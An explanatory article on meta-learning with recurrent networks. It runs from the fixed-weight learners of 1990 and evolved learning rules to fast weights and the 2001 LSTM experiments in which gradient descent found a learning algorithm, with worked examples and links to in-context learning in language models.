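# Recurrent networks that learn to learn, from fixed-weight learners to RL² and learned optimisers, and what in-context learning research took from them

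## How a network can learn without changing its weights

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. A person usually chooses the learning algorithm, but in meta-learning the training produces the algorithm, or a good part of it. One of the oldest methods uses a recurrent neural network, whose internal activity at one step feeds into its activity at the next. From about 1990, researchers showed that such a network can learn a new task after training, when its weights (the strengths of its connections) no longer change. Its activity still changes, and those changes carry out the learning algorithm.

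Learning with fixed weights is an exception to the usual picture, in which a neural network learns only by adjusting its weights. Large language models are another exception, since they pick up tasks from their input while their weights stay the same. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents findings which suggest that pretraining these models is itself a kind of meta-learning. To see how this can work, it helps to separate two things that a network stores: its weights and its hidden state.

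### Weights and hidden state

A neural network consists of units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. Each unit multiplies every incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum, often the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. In a feedforward network, values run from input to output, and the network loses its entire state after each example, as Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015) point out in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*.

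A recurrent network keeps something. Its units receive the current input and also the values that the units had one step earlier. Two equations describe the simplest version:

h(t) = σ(U x(t) + W h(t−1) + b)

ŷ(t) = softmax(V h(t) + c)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, ŷ(t) is the output, σ is the sigmoid, and softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The matrices U, W and V and the offsets b and c, all called weights here, are the same at every step. The hidden state h(t) is the list of unit values that the network carries from one step to the next. The first equation is the recurrent update.

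Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, described a recurrent network's activity as short-term memory and its slowly changing weights as long-term memory. The short-term memory can hold many different states. With N units that can only be on or off, a network has 2^N possible states, so twenty units give more than a million. Lipton and colleagues also cite a 1991 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved that a recurrent network of finite size with sigmoid-like units can simulate a universal Turing machine. In principle, then, the recurrent update could compute a learning algorithm. But the C programming language can express any algorithm too, and that doesn't make it a solution to machine learning. Lipton and colleagues see the advantage of recurrent networks in the fact that their outputs change smoothly with their weights, so a computer can search for good weights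 by following a gradient.

### Backpropagation through time and the LSTM

The search works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. For each weight, the training procedure computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A weight's effect in a recurrent network is hard to trace because the weight affects the current output both directly and through every earlier hidden state. Werbos (1990), in *Backpropagation Through Time*, illustrates the general problem with two equations, z₂ = 4z₁ and z₃ = 3z₁ + 5z₂. Raising z₁ by 1 directly increases z₃ by 3. It also increases z₂ by 4, which adds 20 to z₃, so the total effect is 23. Backpropagation computes such total effects exactly for all weights in one backward pass.

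Backpropagation through time applies backpropagation to a recurrent network by unfolding it into one copy per time step. The hidden state connects each copy to the next, so a loop of 100 steps becomes a chain of 100 layers with identical weights. The procedure runs the chain forward, computes the losses, and works back from the last step to the first. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains that, because the copies share weights, the gradient for each weight is the sum of its contributions over all the steps.

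Backpropagation through time tends to fail over long sequences. Each step back multiplies the error signal by a recurrent weight and by the slope of the unit's activation function. Without the slope, a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.9 would retain about 0.00003 of the signal after 100 steps, and a weight of 1.1 would make the signal grow about 14,000-fold. The slope makes the shrinking worse. For a standard sigmoid it never exceeds 0.25, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that the signal therefore tends to vanish as long as the weights stay below 4.0 in absolute value. This affects meta-learning more than most applications, because the evidence about which task is at hand often comes early in the sequence and the errors that depend on it come much later.

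Their remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It replaces the ordinary unit with a memory cell, whose internal state s(t) connects to itself with a fixed weight of exactly 1, so that an error signal can travel back along it without shrinking or growing. Gates control the access to the cell. In its modern form the cell follows these two equations:

s(t) = f(t) · s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

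h(t) = o(t) · tanh(s(t))

The candidate value g(t) comes from the current input and the previous h. The input gate i(t), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate o(t) sets how much of the cell's content reaches the rest of the network. The tanh function is a curve like the sigmoid, but it ranges from −1 to 1. The forget gate f(t) sets how much of the old content survives. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to f(t) = 1 at every step. It could already bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, but on an endless stream of input the cell's content could grow without limit until the network broke down. *Learning to forget* (2000) introduced the forget gate so that a cell could learn to reset itself.

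Each gate is itself a sigmoid unit with fixed weights, which takes the current input and the previous h. An LSTM can therefore write strongly at one step and hardly at all at the next, although no weight has moved. (Its hidden state, in the sense used here, includes both s and h.)

### Tasks, episodes and the two loops

In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) distinguish a recurrent network that learns to learn from an ordinary one by its training data. Ordinary training uses many examples of one mapping from inputs to answers, while meta-training uses many examples from each of many mappings.

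Their simplest case was the set of all sixteen functions that take two bits and return one, such as AND, OR and XOR. The training sequence contained 100 functions from this set in random order, with 256 random examples of each, so a full pass had 25,600 examples. The task distribution is the family from which the training tasks come. A task episode is the whole period in which the network works on one task and keeps its hidden state, which here lasted 256 examples.

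At each step the network received the two bits and the correct answer for the previous step, a delayed target. It needed these answers to work out which function was in force, but if it had received the current answer, it could simply have copied it to the output.

For any pair of input bits, eight of the sixteen functions return 1 and eight return 0, so a network that ignores the delayed targets can do no better than output 0.5 every time. To get below that error, it has to use the earlier answers. One answer cuts the candidates from sixteen to eight, and once all four input pairs have come up, a single function remains. Gradient descent on the total error thus favours weights that make the hidden state record what the answers have revealed, without anyone specifying how. In *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Huisman, Moerland and colleagues make it central to the method that the network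 cannot solve the training tasks without learning.

The method uses two nested loops. The outer loop, or meta-training, draws a task, runs the network through it with the weights fixed, backpropagates the losses through the whole run and then adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this over many tasks. The inner loop is the fast learning within one task, and in the plain version of the method it consists only of the recurrent update. After meta-training, only the inner loop runs. The network can then improve on a new task without changing any weights, which is called fixed-weight learning. Cotter and Conwell argued in 1990 that networks were capable of it.

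### A running mean, by hand

A very small example shows that nothing mysterious is going on. A unit receives a number y(t) at each step and keeps an estimate m(t) of the average so far:

m(t) = m(t−1) + (y(t) − m(t−1)) / t

Start with m(0) = 0 and feed in 4, 6 and 8.

m(1) = 0 + (4 − 0)/1 = 4

m(2) = 4 + (6 − 4)/2 = 5

m(3) = 5 + (8 − 5)/3 = 6

Suppose the numbers come from a noisy source with a true average of 6. The error of the estimate then falls from 2 to 1 to 0. Reaching exactly zero is a coincidence of these numbers, but the estimate should improve with more readings. If the readings are independent, the expected squared error after t of them is the variance of the noise divided by t. The rule stayed the same. Only m and the step count t changed, and both are activity. If they are reset and the same unit receives 20 and 22, it gives 20 and then 21.

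The factor 1/t scales a signal, as a weight does, but it changes at every step, so in a network with fixed weights it must itself be a signal. An LSTM can carry this signal in its gates. Rewritten as m(t) = (1 − 1/t) · m(t−1) + (1/t) · y(t), the rule matches the equation for an LSTM's memory cell, with the forget gate at 1 − 1/t and the input gate at 1/t. At the second step both gates are at one half; at the third, the cell keeps two thirds of the old content and adds one third of the new. (A real LSTM would need inputs scaled to the range of its candidate value, and its gates only approach 0 and 1.) Another cell must keep track of the step. Younger and colleagues found a signal roughly proportional to 1/t in a network they had meta-trained on quadratic functions. They believed that it gave more influence to errors early in the sequence, but they had not analysed the network's algorithm in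 detail.

The rule is also gradient descent on the squared error ½(y − m)². The gradient with respect to m is −(y − m), so a descent step of size 1/t gives exactly the update above. If m were the weight of a small model, the same arithmetic would count as training, but here m is a value in the hidden state.

The fixed part of the rule can also hold knowledge. Suppose that the true averages across the task distribution cluster around 5 and spread about as widely as the noise in a single reading, with both following normal curves. The best rule then starts at 5 and divides by t + 1 instead of t. On readings of 4, 6 and 8, it gives 4.5, 5 and 5.75. For this source, whose true average is 6, the final estimate is slightly worse than the plain mean. Over the whole task distribution, however, the rule is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it is best on average given everything observed so far. The outer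 loop pushes the weights toward rules like this one, which fit the training tasks. The same rule would do poorly on a source with an average of 500, because it would pull the early estimates toward 5.

### Where the knowledge of a task can sit

In the running mean example, the hidden state holds everything learned about the current task. The same was true in the LSTM experiments of 2001. Huisman and colleagues recount that two groups, Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, extended this method to learning from reward in 2016. The method is simple because the network needs no extra machinery, but it limits how much the network can store about a task. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, point out that a network with N units has on the order of N activations to learn with, but on the order of N² weights that encode the algorithm. A network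 with 100 units would have about 100 activations and 10,000 weights. They argue that this ratio encourages overfitting, so the weights often come to encode solutions to the training tasks instead of a general way to learn. The order of the examples can also be a problem. The running mean of 4, 6 and 8 is 6 in any order, but a trained LSTM's result may depend on the order of its examples, and Huisman and colleagues suspect that this hurts its performance.

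An external memory lets a network store more information. The network writes to a separate store and reads from it at later steps, so how much it can keep no longer depends on its number of units. In 2016, Santoro and colleagues used this approach in their memory-augmented network, where an LSTM did the reading and writing.

A network can also keep what it learns in fast weights, which are connection strengths that the network itself or another network rewrites while it processes a sequence. The slow weights that control the rewriting are set by the outer loop and stay fixed. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe fast weights as a short-term memory in the form of a matrix, whereas a conventional recurrent network has only a vector, or list of numbers. For 100 units, the matrix can have 10,000 entries. Schmidhuber worked on networks that modify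 their own weights in the early 1990s, and a family of recurrent language models has since adopted the matrix-shaped state. In such networks, there is little difference between a weight and an activation. Kirsch and Schmidhuber replaced every weight of a network with a tiny LSTM, all sharing the same parameters. The resulting network had about 257,200 values that change during learning, controlled by about 2,400 that do not.

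The remaining place to store what is learned is the parameters of a separate model. Andrychowicz and colleagues in 2016, and Ravi and Larochelle in 2017, fed their LSTM gradients instead of training examples, and it proposed updates to the weights of a second network. The LSTM is a learned optimiser and the second network is its optimisee. Within a task, the optimisee's weights change while the LSTM's stay fixed.

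Much of this would now be called in-context learning, a term that comes from language models. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), Brown and colleagues defined the term in 2020 as a language model's ability to infer and perform a new task from its context alone, which could apply to any architecture, but later work narrowed it to transformers trained to predict the next token. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen (2024) argues for broadening the term instead, so that the familiar case, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples, is one part of a much wider range of meta-learned adaptation.

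In-context learning in a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, means that the trained model improves at a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. The model holds what it has picked up about the task in the activations computed at earlier positions in the input, rather than in a fixed-size hidden state carried from step to step. It draws on those activations through attention, a weighted look-up over the earlier positions.

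## 1987 to 2000: networks built or evolved to learn with fixed weights

The case for fixed-weight learning began with Cotter and Conwell (1990), who proved in *Fixed-weight networks can learn* that a recurrent network whose weights never change can approximate a learning algorithm that works by changing weights. Their theorem applied to most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use. They demonstrated it by converting a network that learns by backpropagation into a fixed-weight system. They concluded that a system can show learning behaviour with no change in its synapses, a term used at the time for both artificial and biological connections.

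A learning algorithm has the form w(t+1) = F(w(t), d(t)), where w is the list of weights, d is the current example with its correct answer, and F is the update rule, which stays fixed while the weights change. A recurrent network has the same form, h(t+1) = G(h(t), x(t)), with the hidden state h in place of the weights and the input x in place of the example. If the network's fixed weights make G close enough to F, the hidden state takes roughly the values that the learning algorithm's weights would have taken.

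Cotter and Conwell (1991), in *Learning algorithms and fixed dynamics*, described this as an equivalence between learning algorithms and dynamic systems whose equations have fixed coefficients. They also concluded that one simple synaptic rule, such as Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, could probably implement many different learning algorithms. Knowing the synaptic rule would not be enough to tell which algorithm a brain circuit runs, because the algorithm might depend on fixed parameters spread throughout the network.

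### Turning a weight into a signal

In their 2001 paper, Younger and colleagues drew the conversion for a network with a single synapse. They started from the conventional arrangement, where the synapse multiplies an input x by a weight w, and a separate procedure computes the new weight from the input, output, error and old weight.

A recurrent subnetwork then replaces the procedure. It can do this because a large enough network of ordinary units can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range, and the update is such a function. The subnetwork needs a loop to store the old weight, which now circulates as a signal. A product unit, which multiplies two incoming signals, replaces the synapse. It receives x and the signal from the loop, so no weight has to change. If the designer wants only ordinary units, a small network that approximates multiplication can replace the product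 unit.

The delta rule, one of the simplest learning rules, shows the result in numbers. It moves a weight in proportion to the error times the input:

w := w + 0.5(y − wx)x

Suppose the function to learn is y = 2x, x is always 1, and the stored signal m starts at 0.

| Step | Stored signal m | Output m·x | Error y − m·x | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
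| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.25 | +0.125 |

Each step halves the distance to 2. The wiring needs only a few fixed numbers. One product unit computes the output m·x. Connections of strength 1 and −1 subtract that output from the correct answer to give the error, and another product unit multiplies the error by x. A connection of strength 0.5 adds the result to the loop, which returns m to itself with a strength of exactly 1. If the task changes to y = −x when the signal stands at 1.75, the signal moves to 0.375, then to −0.3125, and on toward −1. The same wiring can learn either function. (The example ignores the timing of signals around the loop, as the 2001 drawing does.)

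Ordinary units only add up their inputs and apply a fixed curve, so they can't multiply two inputs directly. But a network of them that can approximate squaring can also approximate multiplication, because mx = ((m + x)² − (m − x)²)/4. For example, with m = 1.5 and x = 1, the formula gives (6.25 − 0.25)/4 = 1.5.

In *Universal Approximation by Phase Series and Fixed-Weight Networks*, Cotter and Conwell (1993) converted a network with variable weights into one with fixed weights by bringing the variable weights in as inputs. They showed that a weak form of universal approximation, with a bound on energy, still holds. In their example, a Fourier series network, which adds up waves, the conversion only doubled the number of neurons. This is probably because of the identity 2 cos φ cos θ = cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ − φ), which means that two neurons whose inputs are shifted by φ in opposite directions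 can replace one neuron with an adjustable strength of 2 cos φ.

The construction is still in use. In *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses*, Capone and Falorsi (2026) train one network to approximate the product of stored signals and inputs, and another to approximate the weight update. They then connect the two so that the updates accumulate in the signals the first network reads. Gain modulation, in which one input to a neuron scales its response to the others, serves as the product unit. They also extend the method to learning from reward and to steering a simulated ant. Like Cotter and Conwell, they relate their work to the brain. Gradient-based rules use information that is not available at a single synapse, so Capone and Falorsi argue that whole circuits may be a more natural place to implement these rules.

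### The on-line learning networks of 1999

Nine years after the theorem, *Fixed-weight on-line learning* (Younger, Conwell and Cotter, 1999) presented four working networks of this kind. All four were high-order networks, meaning they contained units that multiply signals. Two had standard backpropagation built into their weights. The other two used another, more efficient gradient-descent rule, which the researchers had discovered by examining variations in the wiring. In tests, all four learned functions from a Boolean set and from a continuous one. They learned "on-line", meaning continuously during normal operation, with no outside procedure to start or stop the learning.

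The networks tolerated small changes to most of their weights, but not to the recurrent connections that stored information. Those had to be accurate to within 0.5%. The delta-rule example gives a feel for this. If the loop has a strength of 0.995 instead of 1 and no updates arrive, the signal keeps only about 61% of its value after 100 steps. At 1.005, it grows by about 65%. Regular updates hide most of the damage, since with a loop of 0.995 the signal would settle at 1.98 instead of 2, but a loop of 0.9 would leave it at 1.67. Younger and colleagues later gave the same requirement, a loop weight of 1.0 with a linear unit, as one of two reasons why the LSTM could meta-learn when other networks failed. (They added that the exact constraint is slightly looser.)

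Another weakness is that the network must keep receiving the correct answers. In the example, if the input that carries the answer fell to zero, the network would take zero as the answer and halve its stored signal at every step. *Dynamical learning of dynamics* criticises a whole line of work on learning in network activity on these grounds, including control experiments that two researchers at Ford published between 1994 and 1997. It argues that these studies assume the correct answer is present during testing because the network would otherwise unlearn. That is acceptable for tracking or prediction, where the next observation supplies the answer, but awkward for ordinary supervised learning, where the network is usually meant to work without the answers once it has learned.

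### Training one network for several systems

Lee Feldkamp and Gintaras Puskorius at the Ford Research Laboratory got adaptive behaviour from fixed weights without designing a learning rule. In 1996, they and Moore reported on a single recurrent network that predicted the next value of 13 different time series. When the input switched from one series to another, the network predicted well again after a short adjustment period. It also did well on new series whose parameters differed modestly from those in training.

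A year later, in *Fixed-Weight Controller for Multiple Systems*, Feldkamp and Puskorius tried something similar in control. They used three simulated systems, each with three state variables and three control inputs. Without control, one settles at values that depend on where it starts, another moves quasi-periodically, and the third is chaotic. Suykens and colleagues had shown that one could train a separate controller for each. Feldkamp and Puskorius wanted one network with one set of weights to bring all three systems to zero, and gave it no signal identifying which system it was controlling.

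The controller was small, with two recurrent layers of eight and six units. Backpropagation through time, cut off after 20 steps, supplied the gradients, and a Kalman filter method turned them into weight changes. Each change had to suit all the systems at once. Feldkamp and Puskorius (1998), in *A signal processing framework based on dynamic neural networks*, explain this "multistream" technique as a protection against forgetting, since a network trained on one system after another tends to lose what it learned earlier.

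In the harder version of the task, each system needed a different constant control signal to stay near zero. Once a system has come to rest, the controller's recent inputs are much the same for every system, but the correct output differs. The hidden state therefore has to encode which system the network is controlling. To Feldkamp and Puskorius, this seemed to rule out a feedforward network that sees only a limited number of past outputs.

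The tests switched from one system to another without resetting anything, and the controller stabilised the new system each time. Feldkamp and Puskorius also restarted each system and the controller from random states a million times and recorded the largest value of any state variable from 100 steps after each restart. Without noise, this maximum was 0.0015 in the easier version and 0.1294 in the harder one. With noise, the controller occasionally lost control briefly, about once in 12,500 steps for the chaotic system, and state variables rose above 0.75 before quickly returning. A controller trained only without noise did very badly with noise. Feldkamp and Puskorius pointed out that none of these results prove stability.

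Whether to call this learning is debatable. The controller had been trained on all three systems, and Feldkamp and Puskorius expected it to work only for those systems and modest variations of them. They called the ability context recognition and advised against labelling it "robust" or "adaptive" until someone had analysed it. The 1999 networks could learn any function from a very large set, which is a greater achievement than recognising one of three known systems. But their learning rule was built in, whereas nobody had to work one out for the Ford controller. Prokhorov, Feldkamp and Tyukin (2002), in *Adaptive behavior with fixed weights in RNN*, argued that such behaviour is a natural consequence of prior training.

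### Fast weights and networks that modify themselves

Other researchers of the period let the weights change but tried to learn the rule that changes them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber divide neural meta-learners without a fixed gradient-descent inner loop into those with a learnable mechanism for updating weights and those that run the whole learning algorithm inside a black-box model such as a recurrent network.

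Jürgen Schmidhuber had been working on learning to learn since 1987. In 1992 he published a design that Irie and Gershman treat as the origin of today's fast weight programmers. It has a slow network and a fast one. At each step, the slow network takes the input and computes how to change the fast network's weights, and the fast network then uses the changed weights to compute the output.

In a simple version, the instructions consist of two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the fast weight matrix W changes by their outer product:

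W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ

Suppose that W starts at zero, the key is (1, 0) and the value is (2, 5). The update writes 2 and 5 into the first column of W. If the network later multiplies W by (1, 0), it gets (2, 5) back. If it multiplies W by (0, 1), it gets zeros, because it has stored nothing under that key. A single step is thus enough to store an association, with no gradient descent involved. (The same arithmetic later turned up in simplified forms of transformer attention.)

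The stored signal m in the delta-rule example is effectively also a fast weight, because it multiplies the input as a weight would. The main difference between the two designs is that Cotter and Conwell copied a known update rule into the network, while Schmidhuber wanted gradient descent to find one.

In 1993 Schmidhuber eliminated the separate slow network. His self-referential network had special units with which it could read and modify its own weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues, in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), call this line of work perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning. Because the whole system is differentiable, gradient descent can train the network and its learning algorithm together, with few restrictions on the algorithm. They add that this generality makes the learning rules very difficult to train.

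From 1990, Bengio and colleagues restricted the search much more. They proposed learning the rule that updates each synapse, so that the inner loop could run without backpropagation. A rule with a few parameters is far easier to search for than a network that can rewrite itself in any way, but it can express far fewer algorithms.

### Evolved learning rules

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, used evolution as another way to search for learning rules. A genetic algorithm started with a population of essentially useless rules and improved them by selection and recombination. Each rule gave the change in a connection's weight as a function of four quantities available at that connection: the input activation a, the output o, the training signal t and the current weight w. The function was a weighted sum of these quantities and their six pairwise products, multiplied by an overall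 scale factor. Every connection in a network used the same function.

A string of 35 bits encoded such a rule, five bits for the scale and three for each of the ten coefficients. One of the possible strings sets the scale to 4, the coefficient of a·o to −2, the coefficient of a·t to 2 and all the others to zero. This gives

Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

which is the delta rule again, with a larger step than in the earlier example and with sigmoid output units.

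Chalmers scored each rule by creating networks with random weights, letting each learn a task by that rule, and measuring how well it had adapted after a set time. The environment contained thirty tasks, each with two to seven inputs and one output, and an evolutionary run typically used twenty of them. All the tasks were linearly separable, so a single-layer network could solve them. Chalmers used many tasks because a general ability to learn is worth evolving only in a varied environment, since evolution can build in the right response when the environment is static. Designers of meta-training draw tasks from a distribution for the same reason.

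The delta rule evolved, along with several other successful rules. This is impressive for a process that starts from nothing useful, but the search space had been designed to include the delta rule. Chalmers raised this objection himself and answered that single-layer networks have a good learning rule simple enough to include without making the search space too arbitrary.

Ten years later, Runarsson and Jonsson used a genetic algorithm to evolve neural networks that served as learning rules. These rules could be more complicated than a sum of ten terms. According to Younger and colleagues, Runarsson and Jonsson found that the evolved networks learned fast and that the resulting rule was biased towards the class of problems on which it had evolved.

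The review *Learning and evolution* describes work from 1995 in which Yamauchi and Beer evolved recurrent networks with constant connection weights. From the outside, the networks appeared to do reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, but only their activations changed.

### Why neither proofs nor evolution scaled

By 2000, there was a proof that fixed-weight learners exist, a recipe for building them and several small examples. None of this led to large systems, partly because of the size of the networks required. Younger, Conwell and Cotter found that the resources their 1999 networks needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of synapses. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million synapses, and each would need its own storage loop and two product units if wired as in the delta-rule example.

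Proportional growth is manageable, but the larger problem is that the added machinery brings little benefit. A network with backpropagation built into its weights learns about as well as backpropagation, which an ordinary program can run with much less machinery. (Cotter and Conwell did see a use in special hardware, since they thought their fixed-weight networks suitable for chips and optical devices.) Fixed-weight learning is useful mainly if the network's algorithm suits its tasks better than the standard one. The theorem gives no way to find such an algorithm, because it starts from a known rule. The more efficient rule of 1999 came from people looking at variations of the wiring, and that work doesn't get easier as networks grow.

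Evolution searches for new algorithms, but each attempt provides little information. Chalmers had to run each candidate on a whole set of tasks to get a single fitness value, which showed how good the rule was but not which coefficient to change, or in which direction. This was manageable with 35 bits, which allow about 34 billion different strings, because good rules were simple and all connections shared the same one. At three bits per weight, a fixed-weight network with 1,000 connections would need a string of 3,000 bits. A genetic algorithm doesn't try every string, but it still has only one number per candidate to guide its search. Younger and colleagues judged that for large networks the computation could become intractable.

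A gradient gives a direction for every weight at once. The importance of this became clear later, when *Backpropagated plasticity* (2017) reported on networks with millions of parameters in which gradient descent had set how strongly each connection changes with activity. Gradients alone were not enough, since Schmidhuber's self-modifying networks used them in the early 1990s and were still hard to train. The Ford experiments were more encouraging because they had used gradients to train an ordinary recurrent network, though only for a few known systems. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) applied gradient descent to whole families of functions and used the LSTM, whose memory cells already had the loop of strength 1 that the hand-built networks needed.

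## 2001: gradient descent finds a learning algorithm inside an LSTM

Cotter and Conwell had shown how to write a known learning rule into a network's fixed weights. Hochreiter and colleagues started from random weights. They argued that a recurrent network with random weights is already a learning machine with a very poor learning algorithm, and hypothesised that gradient descent could derive a good algorithm from it. In the companion paper, Younger and colleagues extended the claim to any recurrent network. They added that the usual training procedure would need no modification, but the training data would have to come from many different functions.

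Even a network with random weights can be called a learner. Its hidden state depends on the examples it has received, and its output depends on the hidden state, so its answers change with the evidence, though not usefully. A small change in the weights alters how the answers change, so gradient descent can make those changes a little more useful at each step.

Hochreiter and colleagues compared using gradient descent to find a learning algorithm in a recurrent network with searching for a better learning program on an ordinary computer. The network's output is differentiable, so gradient descent can improve it, whereas a program's output is discrete, so the program can be improved only by deduction or evolution.

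### The delayed target

Each training sequence comes from one function f. At step j, the network works with the following quantities:

Input: x(j) and y(j−1)

Target for the output: y(j) = f(x(j))

Loss: (ŷ(j) − y(j))²

The network therefore has to store x(j−1) until the matching answer arrives one step later. Hochreiter and colleagues reset the network after each sequence, so it starts each function with no evidence about it.

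The table shows an ideal learner learning XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. The learner starts out knowing only that the function is one of the sixteen Boolean functions of two bits, all equally likely.

| Step | Input x(j) | Delayed target y(j−1) | Best output | Correct answer y(j) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | none | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
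| 3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ideal learner has an error of 0.25 the first time each input pair comes up and no error after that. Its total error is therefore 1 for every function, as long as all four pairs appear.

Hochreiter and colleagues withheld the current target y(j) because they saw no way to stop a network from copying it to the output. Copying would bring the loss to zero on every function, so gradient descent would have no error left to reduce.

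Because the loss includes the error at every step, training also favours networks that learn the function quickly. The first few errors matter less in a long sequence, so Hochreiter and colleagues expected longer sequences to produce slower but more exact learning algorithms.

### Why the state should preserve volume

Hochreiter and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect the LSTM to do well. All examples of a function are equally informative about it, so an example's position in the sequence should not affect how much the final output reflects it. But in a recurrent network, an early example passes through more hidden-state updates than a late one before it reaches the final output.

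Write the hidden state as s(j) = u(s(j−1), x(j), y(j−1)) and the output as o(j) = v(s(j)). For two examples i and j, with i earlier than j, the chain rule gives their effects on the last output o(J):

∂o(J)/∂y(j) = ∂o(J)/∂s(j+1) · ∂s(j+1)/∂y(j)

∂o(J)/∂y(i) = ∂o(J)/∂s(j+1) · ∂s(j+1)/∂s(i+1) · ∂s(i+1)/∂y(i)

Both lines begin with the same factor. At the start of training, when the weights are random, the last factors are also equal on average, because an answer affects the state it enters by the same amount at every step. The remaining difference is the second line's middle factor, the product of the derivatives of each state with respect to the one before. For both examples to carry the same information, the logarithms of the sizes of these derivatives must add up to zero on average. The simplest way is for every derivative to have size 1.

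If each update multiplied differences in the state by 0.9, an answer ten steps older would have only 35% of the influence of a recent one, and at 1.1 it would have 2.6 times as much. When the state consists of many numbers, the corresponding factor is the determinant of a matrix, which measures how much an update expands or shrinks a small volume of possible states. The memory cell of the 1997 LSTM has a determinant of 1, so it preserves volume, because its loop of strength 1 keeps the old content intact and adds the new content to it.

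The argument applies only to the start of training and doesn't limit what a trained network can do. The running mean doesn't preserve volume, because it multiplies its old estimate by 1 − 1/t at every step. All readings still end up with equal influence, because later ones enter with a smaller weight. A random network has no such compensation. Preserving volume also isn't enough, since an update that doubles one number and halves another has a determinant of 1, but repeating it soon makes the second number too small to use.

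### Boolean functions

Hochreiter and colleagues compared architectures on the fourteen Boolean functions that remain after removing XOR and its negation. A single unit can compute any of these fourteen. They tested the LSTM against an Elman network, a simple recurrent network that receives its own previous hidden values as extra inputs, and against two versions of a network with a fully recurrent hidden layer. They trained one version by backpropagation through time and the other by real-time recurrent learning, which computes the gradient while the network runs forward.

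| Network | Hidden layer | Training method | Passes through the data | Test error per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 15 units | Elman's | 5,000 | failed, no figure |
| Fully recurrent | 20 units | backpropagation through time, cut after 2 steps | 40,000 | failed, no figure |
| Fully recurrent | 10 units | real-time recurrent learning | 20,000 | 0.21 |
| LSTM | 6 units and 6 memory cells | LSTM's | 1,000 | 0.038 |

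Only the LSTM succeeded. A network that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.25 on these functions. One that ignores the current input but tracks how often the function has returned 1 could reach about 0.18. The network with an error of 0.21 had therefore learned something about each function, but less than how often it returns 1.

The comparison is weaker than the table suggests. Cutting gradients after two steps prevents training from reinforcing the storage of an answer that becomes useful five or ten steps later, so the network trained this way had little chance of learning to do it. Elman's usual method has a similar limitation because it treats the previous hidden values as plain inputs. Among the methods used to train the LSTM's rivals, only real-time recurrent learning carried gradients further back. The Ford group had already obtained adaptive behaviour from ordinary recurrent networks,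 using a Kalman filter method and gradients that went back 20 steps. The failures of 2001 may therefore be due as much to the training methods as to the architectures.

For all sixteen functions, Hochreiter and colleagues trained only the LSTM, with 256 examples per function. Its test error was 0.0058 per step, down from 0.038 with 64 examples per function. They attributed the improvement to the longer sequences, in which the errors at the start of each function were averaged over more examples. This alone would have reduced the error only to about 0.0095, so the network had also become a better learner. Its errors over a whole sequence add up to about 1.5, close to the ideal learner's total of 1. Some of the difference is probably error that remained after learning, which Hochreiter and colleagues put at no more than 0.002 per example.

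The two papers give different figures for how fast this network learned. Hochreiter and colleagues report six examples per function, while Younger and colleagues report about ten. Random inputs take 8.3 examples on average to cover all four input pairs, so the figure of six presumably rests on a looser standard for learning.

Because there are only sixteen functions, the test sequences could not contain a new one. One could describe the result as recognition of known functions, which is how Feldkamp and Puskorius described their controller. The next two families of functions are continuous, so each test function was almost certainly new to the network.

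### Functions with continuous parameters

The simpler of these families, which Hochreiter and colleagues called semi-linear, has three parameters, each drawn at random between −1 and 1:

y = 0.5(1 + tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃))

With 64 examples per function in training, the LSTM learned a new function in about 10 steps and had a test error of 0.0008. With 1,000 examples per function, it needed about 50 steps. Longer sequences had clearly made the algorithm slower, as Hochreiter and colleagues expected. The evidence that it was also more exact is thin. The largest error after learning fell only from 0.07 to 0.05, and the average test error rose to 0.0025 even though the early errors now counted for less. (The network also made half as many passes through its training data, although each pass was much longer.)

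The harder family consists of quadratic functions of two inputs, with six random coefficients:

y = ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + f

Hochreiter and colleagues scaled the results to between 0.2 and 0.8. They also gave the LSTM a second hidden layer of 40 ordinary units, which sent its values both to the output and back to the first layer. They thought this layer might model the function while the first layer adjusted that model. The network had 5,373 weights, which they considered far too many for the genetic algorithms used in earlier work. They trained it first on 100 examples per function, to encourage fast learning, and then on 1,000.

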